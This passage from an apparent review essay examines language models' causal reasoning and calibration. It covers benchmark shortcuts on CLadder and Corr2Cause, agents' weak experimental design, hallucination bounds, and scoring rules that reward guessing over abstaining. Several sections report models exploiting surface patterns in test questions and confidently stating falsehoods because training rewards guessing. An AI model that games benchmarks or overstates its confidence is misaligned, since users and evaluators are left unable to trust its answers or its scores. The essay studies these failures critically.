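The models improved greatly, but a classifier that does no causal reasoning also scored 87%, because the program that writes the questions leaves patterns in them. For many questions about whether a treatment works, comparing the first two probabilities is enough to find the answer. Clarke and colleagues think the models probably learned these patterns from the many copies of CLadder online. To test this, they deleted the background and the causal graph from each question, and the accuracy of five frontier models fell by at most 4.2 percentage points. Even when they deleted probabilities needed to calculate the answer, the models scored 11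 to 21 points above chance. In one question, removing "hard" from "hard-working" changed GPT-5.2's answers from almost always right to almost always wrong.

This is good evidence that a high CLadder score does not prove causal reasoning, but weaker evidence that the models can't do it. Some accuracy after the deletions could come from background knowledge, since anyone who knows the subject can often guess which way a missing number would point. The results in the table also don't fit the shortcut explanation very well. Collider bias is the false link that appears between two independent causes when someone looks only at cases where their common effect occurred. In CLadder's questions about it, the answer depends entirely on whether the wording includes "not". The random forest used this pattern, and GPT-5.6 Sol evidently did not. On deterministic counterfactuals, where fixed rules determine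 what would have happened, the surface features were useless to the random forest, yet both reasoning models scored above 90%.

Clarke and colleagues also tested the models on CounterBench, a separate set of counterfactual questions. Every GPT model scored between 48% and 53%, with or without reasoning, while the random forest trained on CLadder scored 79%. If the GPT models had been relying on the same patterns as the random forest, they should have done well too. The benchmark or the short prompt may also partly explain why every model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol scored so close to chance.

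Other evidence suggests gradual improvement. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) reports that more capable models less often mistake a question about intervention for one about association, both on CLadder and on an unrelated benchmark. Reasoning models seem able to do many of these calculations, though nobody knows how reliably. This matters less for an agent than it once did, because a short program can do the arithmetic once the graph and the numbers are written down.

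### From correlation to causation

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that CLadder's questions supply everything needed for the answer, so a model never has to do the harder task of judging whether the evidence justifies a causal claim at all.

*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Corr2Cause, a test of whether models can judge which causal claims follow from a set of correlations. Each question lists the correlations among two to six lettered variables, states that there are no hidden variables and proposes a causal claim. The claim is valid only if it holds in every causal graph that fits the list.

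For example, suppose A and C are independent but each correlates with B. Assuming there are no hidden variables lets us infer from these correlations that A and C both cause B, because any other arrangement would make A and C correlate with each other. Suppose instead that A and C correlate, but not among cases with the same value of B. Under the same assumption, three graphs fit: A causes B, which causes C; C causes B, which causes A; or B causes both. No claim about direction is valid in this case.

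About 85% of the test claims were invalid, so a model that always answered "no" would be about 85% accurate. Jin and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high only when a model finds most of the valid claims and accepts few invalid ones. Random guessing scored 20, GPT-4 scored 29, and the best of the 17 models scored 33. *Brain in a Vat* (2023), a critique of language models as a route to AGI, used these results as evidence.

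After further training on Corr2Cause questions, one small model scored 95, but it had learned the wording and variable names more than the logic. Its score fell to 55 when the researchers reworded the claims, and to 68 when they renamed the variables from A, B, C to Z, Y, X.

Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, had more success without any training. They prompted five models to follow a standard procedure one step at a time: connect every pair of variables, remove the links that the independences rule out, then work out which way the remaining links must point. All five improved, and the gains persisted when the problems were reworded and the variables renamed. The models could apparently carry out the steps but did not organise them unprompted. Reinforcement learning on long reasoning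 might reduce this weakness.

### Learning to experiment by reading

Finding a cause by experiment differs from working with somebody else's correlations. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked whether a system could learn to find causes by experiment purely through imitation, as a student might learn to be a scientist from a textbook of past experiments.

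Researchers trained a small network to copy an expert's actions in a world of five variables, A to E, whose causal links changed in every episode. The expert first set each variable in turn and observed the effects, then used the results to make a chosen variable as large as possible. D never influenced E in training. The researchers then put the network in worlds where D was the strongest influence on E and told it to maximise E. It ran the experiments, found the new link, and achieved close to the best possible result. Its choices were closer to the optimal ones than to those of simple rules, such as repeating whichever action had changed E the most.

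Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, the model from the scaling-law study, which had been trained only to predict the next token. In a text game, one property of the objects (colour, shape or texture) determined the reward, and the model could change objects to find out which. The prompt included four worked examples of games in which one of two properties determined the reward. Chinchilla could then handle games in which the third property did, but only when the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

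This is one of the few results in favour of narrow scaling, and it answers the strongest version of Pearl's objection. A record of someone else's experiment is still experimental data when a model reads it. The result doesn't show that reading is enough, because the network still had to intervene in each new world before it could know its causal links. The worlds were also tiny and allowed only a few possible experiments, whereas a scientist has to decide which of a great many variables to consider.

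### Changed conditions

Richens and Everitt asked what an agent must know to cope well when conditions change. Suppose an agent diagnoses infections from patients' temperatures. On an ordinary ward, it needs to know only how often fever and infection occur together. Then it moves to a ward where every patient has taken a drug that lowers fever. If it knows that infections cause fevers, it will realise that a normal temperature is now only weak evidence that a patient has no infection, but if it believes that fevers cause infections, it will expect the drug to have cured them.

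Their theorem generalises this. The agent knows what has changed and must decide without retraining. Its regret, δ, is how far its average payoff falls below the best achievable. If its regret is small for every possible local change to every relevant variable, an observer can reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment from the agent's decisions alone. The errors in that model shrink in proportion to δ when δ is small, and are zero for a perfect agent. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to make good decisions after any such change.

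Richens and Everitt's theorem recovers causal links among variables other than the agent's own actions, including some variables that the agent never observes, while the related theorem by Richens and colleagues recovers the effects of those actions. Richens and Everitt's theorem covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as diagnosing a patient but not treating one, although they expect it to extend further.

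If the theorem's conditions hold, an agent that only recites associations must fail after some change, so robustness is a fair test of the charge that language models are parrots. But nobody has shown that a language model is robust to anything close to every change. The proof also doesn't guarantee that training will succeed. If the training data don't contain enough information to identify the causes, no agent of any size can learn them from those data.

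### Discovering causes by experiment

Several benchmarks from 2026 put language-model agents in charge of the experiments. In Deb, Shah and Krishnan's *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (2026), an agent can observe a simulated system and make a limited number of interventions before it submits a map of the causes. The scores, again F1, count only links with the right direction:

| Method | Score |
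|---|---|
| Classical algorithm with a simple rule for choosing interventions | 42.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31.7 |
| Random map | 23.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.9 |

The language models reported too many causal links, while the classical algorithm reported too few, though most of those were correct. Giving the models statistical tools often made them abstain more, not intervene more usefully. Partly because a random map scores so well, Deb and colleagues present the figures as an audit of a new benchmark, so the exact ranking deserves little weight.

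Other tests point to poor experimentation as a source of agents' errors. *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that agents tended to stop experimenting too early, and that making them check their conclusions for consistency helped. *Causal Discovery Bench* (2026) analysed agents' actions and, among the errors it could attribute to a cause, traced 94% to poor experimental design in systems with linear effects and 85% in nonlinear systems. A typical flaw would be changing two variables at once, so that their effects cannot be separated. With larger budgets, agents in the linear systems tried more variables but did not control their experiments any better. In the nonlinear systems, they ran more controlled experiments and made smaller errors in estimating the size of effects.

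Besides their weaknesses in design, the agents in many runs never built a way to estimate the causes, even though they had already collected enough data to identify them. *ACED-Bench* (2026) also cites a more worrying result from earlier work, in which agents behaved much the same after researchers shuffled the feedback from their experiments, which means they were not learning from the results.

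These are the weakest results in any of the three areas, and the most important for AGI, since research consists largely of finding causes that nobody has described. They may soon be out of date, because the models in Deb and colleagues' test are older than those that did well on ARC-AGI-3. Working out what an action does in an ARC-AGI-3 game is a kind of causal discovery, but the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and nothing else interferes. Patients, markets and cells are noisier, and an agent studying them has to know when a difference is due to chance and when it has enough evidence to stop.

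## Calibration and knowing when to abstain

An agent that has to decide whether it has enough evidence needs an estimate of how likely it is to be right. It is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on each of 100 days, it rains on about 70 of them. A well-calibrated model still makes mistakes, but users can tell from its confidence which answers to check, and it can decline to answer when its confidence is too low.

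Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gives one of three levels of confidence with each answer:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 | 22 | 55% | 5 points |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 10 points |
| 95% | 30 | 24 | 80% | 15 points |

This model is overconfident at every level, and most of all when it is nearly certain. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the share of answers in each row:

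ECE = 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.095

The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², calculated separately for each answer, where p is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At 95% confidence, a right answer contributes 0.0025 and a wrong one 0.9025. The model's average is 0.221, and lower is better.

A low ECE is easy to get. A model that gave every answer 67% confidence, its overall accuracy, would have an ECE of zero, but its confidence would be useless for finding mistakes. Its Brier score would be 0.221. If the model in the table kept its three groups and labelled them 55%, 70% and 80%, its Brier score would improve to 0.210, because the Brier score also improves when confidence separates more reliable answers from less reliable ones.

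### How post-training damages calibration

Next-token prediction favours calibration because the loss is lowest when a model's probabilities match the true ones. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple version of the argument. Suppose the probability of every response that the model rates above a certain threshold is multiplied by a factor s, and all the probabilities are then rescaled to add up to 1. The slope of the loss at s = 1 has the same size as δ, the difference between how often the model produces such responses and how often they occur in the training text. So if δ is not zero, a small change in s would lower the loss, and training tends to find such changes. The argument assumes a network flexible enough to make the adjustment, and it covers only one threshold, while the ECE covers every level of confidence.

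OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 contains the best-known evidence. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model was well calibrated, and reinforcement learning made it worse.

Newer work finds the same pattern. *SupportCal* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the pretrained version of a model to correct the overconfidence of the post-trained version. The method adjusts the temperature, a single number that spreads out or sharpens a model's probabilities, without needing questions with known answers. Earlier methods used only the questions on which the two versions agreed, because forcing agreement on the others can leave a model underconfident. Luo and colleagues found that including a moderate share of the disagreements helped, but the benefit shrank as the share neared the full set.

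Post-training seems to cause overconfidence in several ways. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), models are more confident in an answer that appears as their own earlier output than in the same answer from a user. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites earlier work on reward models, which score a model's answers during training and often favour confident responses whether or not they are right.

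A more basic problem is that reinforcement learning on checkable answers pushes models towards overconfidence. Suppose that on some type of question, one answer is right 60% of the time and another 40%. Under next-token prediction, a model does best by giving them probabilities of 60% and 40%. But if a right answer earns one point and a wrong one nothing, choosing in those proportions earns an average of 0.52 points, while always choosing the first answer earns 0.60. Training therefore pushes the first answer's probability towards 100%, although it is still right only 60% of the time.

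*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that such training raised models' confidence on mathematics problems and worsened their overconfidence. However, every base model in the study already had an expected calibration error above 0.3, so pretraining does not always leave a model well calibrated. This may be because pretraining calibrates a model's predictions of the next token, not its confidence in the result of a long solution. Once a model has written out a faulty derivation, it assigns a probability close to 1 to the final answer that follows from it.

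Developers can recover some of the lost calibration. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) reports that making calibration part of the reinforcement learning objective reduced expected calibration error on content-moderation data. Rescaling a model's confidence after training, using examples with known answers, also helped, and combining the two methods tended to work best.

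### A lower bound on errors

AI researchers call a plausible falsehood from a language model a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They prove that pretraining should produce such errors even if the training text contains none.

The proof connects writing statements with judging them. Imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements from the training distribution and the other half are random errors. The model's own probabilities serve as the judge, so that any response above a threshold counts as valid. If this judge misclassifies a share m of the items, then

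error rate ≥ 2m − V/E − δ

V is the largest number of valid responses to any prompt, and E is the smallest number of erroneous ones. When the prompt asks for someone's birthday, V is 2 (the right date and "I don't know") and E is 364, so V/E is about 0.005. If m is 15% and δ is zero, at least 29% of the model's responses must be wrong.

A second bound concerns arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern, such as the birthdays of strangers. It depends on the singleton rate r, the share of training examples that state a fact found nowhere else in the data. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing. If a collector has caught 100 butterflies, and 20 of them are the only examples of their species, the chance that the next one belongs to a new species is about 20%. In the same way, facts that appear once indicate how many facts the training data missed altogether. With N training examples, and with a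 probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ r − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

For birthdays, with r = 20%, 100 million examples and δ = 0, the error rate is at least 18%. Kalai and colleagues describe an algorithm whose error rate comes close to this bound, so nobody could prove a much stronger bound from the same assumptions.

Both bounds assume error-free training text, and they are informative only if δ is small. Real text contains mistakes, which should raise the error rate further. The second bound also requires the facts to be random and independent of one another, so it does not apply to mathematics, where one fact can follow from others.

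*Innovation* (2026) points out that the earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala had no separate notion of truth. It treated anything that the source documents could contain as a "fact", so a model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating if it stated a truth missing from Wikipedia. The 2025 version can limit errors to real falsehoods, but only by assuming that everything in the training text is true.

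The bounds allow for a language model that never hallucinates, although some people have concluded that language models always will. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers from a database or a calculator and responds "I don't know" to everything else. Its δ is large because it produces "I don't know" far more often than its training text does, so the bounds do not force it to make errors. However, a model cannot both imitate confident human writing closely and avoid errors about facts it has had no chance to learn.

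The calibration that pretraining produces is not enough to prevent false statements. A base model that has no information about a stranger's birthday could give each of the 365 dates the same probability, which is perfectly calibrated. But people who write about birthdays usually just state them, so the model will pick a date and state it without showing the reader how low its probability was.

### Why tests reward guessing

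Post-training could teach a model to decline such questions. Kalai and colleagues think it often fails to do so because of how tests are scored. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, so guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but possibly less than it gave for a fair answer that contained falsehoods.

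Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A threshold of 75% gives a penalty of 3 points (they print 2, but their formula gives 3). If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is then p − 3(1 − p). At 60% confidence this is −0.6, so the model should abstain and take zero. At 80% it is +0.2, so it should answer. The table shows expected scores for several penalties:

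| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The right threshold depends on the purpose. Someone looking for ideas for a novel may want guesses, while a pharmacist checking a dose does not. Because the instructions include the threshold, one model can adapt to each purpose, and testers can check whether it abstains more as the penalty rises.

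Kalai and colleagues probably put too much weight on public tests. Developers choose their own training rewards, so OpenAI, where three of the four researchers worked, could penalise wrong answers in training even if leaderboards don't. But companies do have an incentive not to, because a company that did so would fall behind on most of the tests its customers read about.

### How often current models abstain

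In December 2024, the best models scored below 50% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Results like this help explain the pessimism about factuality in the AAAI report.

AA-Omniscience, a newer test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, measures abstention as well as knowledge. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the current version has 3,000 private questions and allows no tools, so a model has to answer from memory or decline. The hallucination rate is the share of questions that a model answers wrongly instead of declining, among those it does not get right. A model that gets 60% of questions right, gets 20% wrong and declines 20% has a hallucination rate of 50%.

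The September results below come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) and the October ones from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Model and test date | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, September | 50% | 15% | 8% | 43% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 63% | 51% | 19% | 18% |
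| Gemini 4 Argon, October | 48% | 4% | 2% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, October | 58% | 11% | 5% | 37% |

The scores from the two months are not comparable because, in between, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy and revised ambiguous ones. The newer test keeps the questions that current models find hard, so 58% is not a small advance on the 2024 SimpleQA scores.

In the September figures, the ranking depends on the scoring rule. Without a penalty for wrong answers, Astra leads Argon by 13 points. Deducting one point for each wrong answer nearly ties them, with Astra at 44 and Argon at 43. Deducting three puts Argon ahead by about 28 to 6. The instructions didn't mention a penalty, and Astra might have abstained more if they had.

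In October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both had a hallucination rate of 50%, compared with 11% for Carbon. Yet Carbon and Opus 5.5 had similar scores on Artificial Analysis's index of overall ability, 59 and 58. This suggests that abstention depends mostly on how developers train a model. Size does not seem to be the deciding factor either. *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), an arrowtsx.dev blog post that quotes Artificial Analysis's results from June, gives a rate of 28% for GLM-5.2 and 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has about twice as many parameters. This is only weak evidence, because the two models come from different companies and differ in much more than size.

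Scoring has begun to change in the direction Kalai and colleagues wanted. In Artificial Analysis's index, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% and avoiding hallucinations for 5%. Under these weights, a model that gets half the questions right and declines the rest gains from answering one more only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. Humanity's Last Exam was one of the nine benchmarks that gave no credit for abstaining, but Artificial Analysis uses a version that lets models decline to answer.

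### Forecasting questions without known answers

The answers to a factual test may be in a model's training data. Forecasting is a cleaner test because the events have not happened yet. Its scoring can also penalize overconfidence. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 70% has an expected Brier score of 0.21, while a forecast of 99% has one of 0.29, where lower is better.

According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a Brier score of 0.101 in October 2025 on ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Superforecasters scored 0.081 (lower is better). By July 2026 the institute had concluded in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the best AI systems had probably caught up.

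In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous critic Dominus (2026) disputes the interpretation of part of this result. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters receive the market price, which is already a good estimate of the probability. Dominus found that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by August scored worse than the price on these questions. None beat it after a correction for the number of tests, which is necessary because about 26 of 527 would pass an ordinary 5% significance test by luck. The superforecasters' median did not beat the price either. These questions therefore provide little evidence of who can forecast well without a market price to copy, but the criticism does not apply to the rest of the benchmark.

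The Metaculus Cup, a contest on the forecasting website Metaculus, provides separate evidence. It is open to both people and bots, which are AI systems that forecast automatically. In summer 2025, one of the site's own bots, a Gemini model with a news search service, came 37th of 551. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that on 20 August a bot was leading the summer 2026 contest and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, 2026) reported that AI systems held the top two places when the contest ended in September, the first time any AI had won.

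Metaculus also compares a team of its professional forecasters with a team of the best bots on the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score per question relative to the professionals, where zero is a tie:

| Season | Bots relative to professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
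| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The two teams are statistically tied in the latest results. If they were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear about 93% of the time (p = 0.935). They could still differ modestly, because outcomes vary so much from question to question that the comparison could miss a difference of that size. Professionals also took the top four places when Wilson ranked everyone individually. The tie holds only for the ten best bots, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

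These contests test whole systems, which may search the news and combine several forecasts, so they are evidence for broad scaling. A system as overconfident as the models in the mathematics study could not match professionals under this kind of scoring.

### A fault of the method or of the scoring?

The evidence suggests that poor calibration comes mainly from the way models are scored. Next-token prediction pushes a model's probabilities towards the true ones, but the reinforcement learning behind many recent gains in reasoning can push them away because its usual reward does not depend on the model's confidence. Researchers have reduced this damage in language models by changing the reward. Forecasting systems have also become competitive with professionals in contests where overconfidence loses points.

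The method has one limit, because training can't teach a model facts that its data lack. When a fact is missing, a well-calibrated model can only decline to answer, search or ask. Declining too often makes a model less useful, as it would an employee. In October, Argon avoided nearly all false answers partly by leaving half the questions unanswered.

Changing the scoring is also harder for work without a clear right answer. A forecast can be checked on a known date, but a company may never learn whether a strategy memo was right, or whether the strategy failed because of bad luck. Developers then depend on people's ratings, and raters who cannot check an answer may prefer one that sounds confident. Calibration learned on questions with known answers might carry over to this work, but the factual tests and forecasting contests do not measure whether it does.
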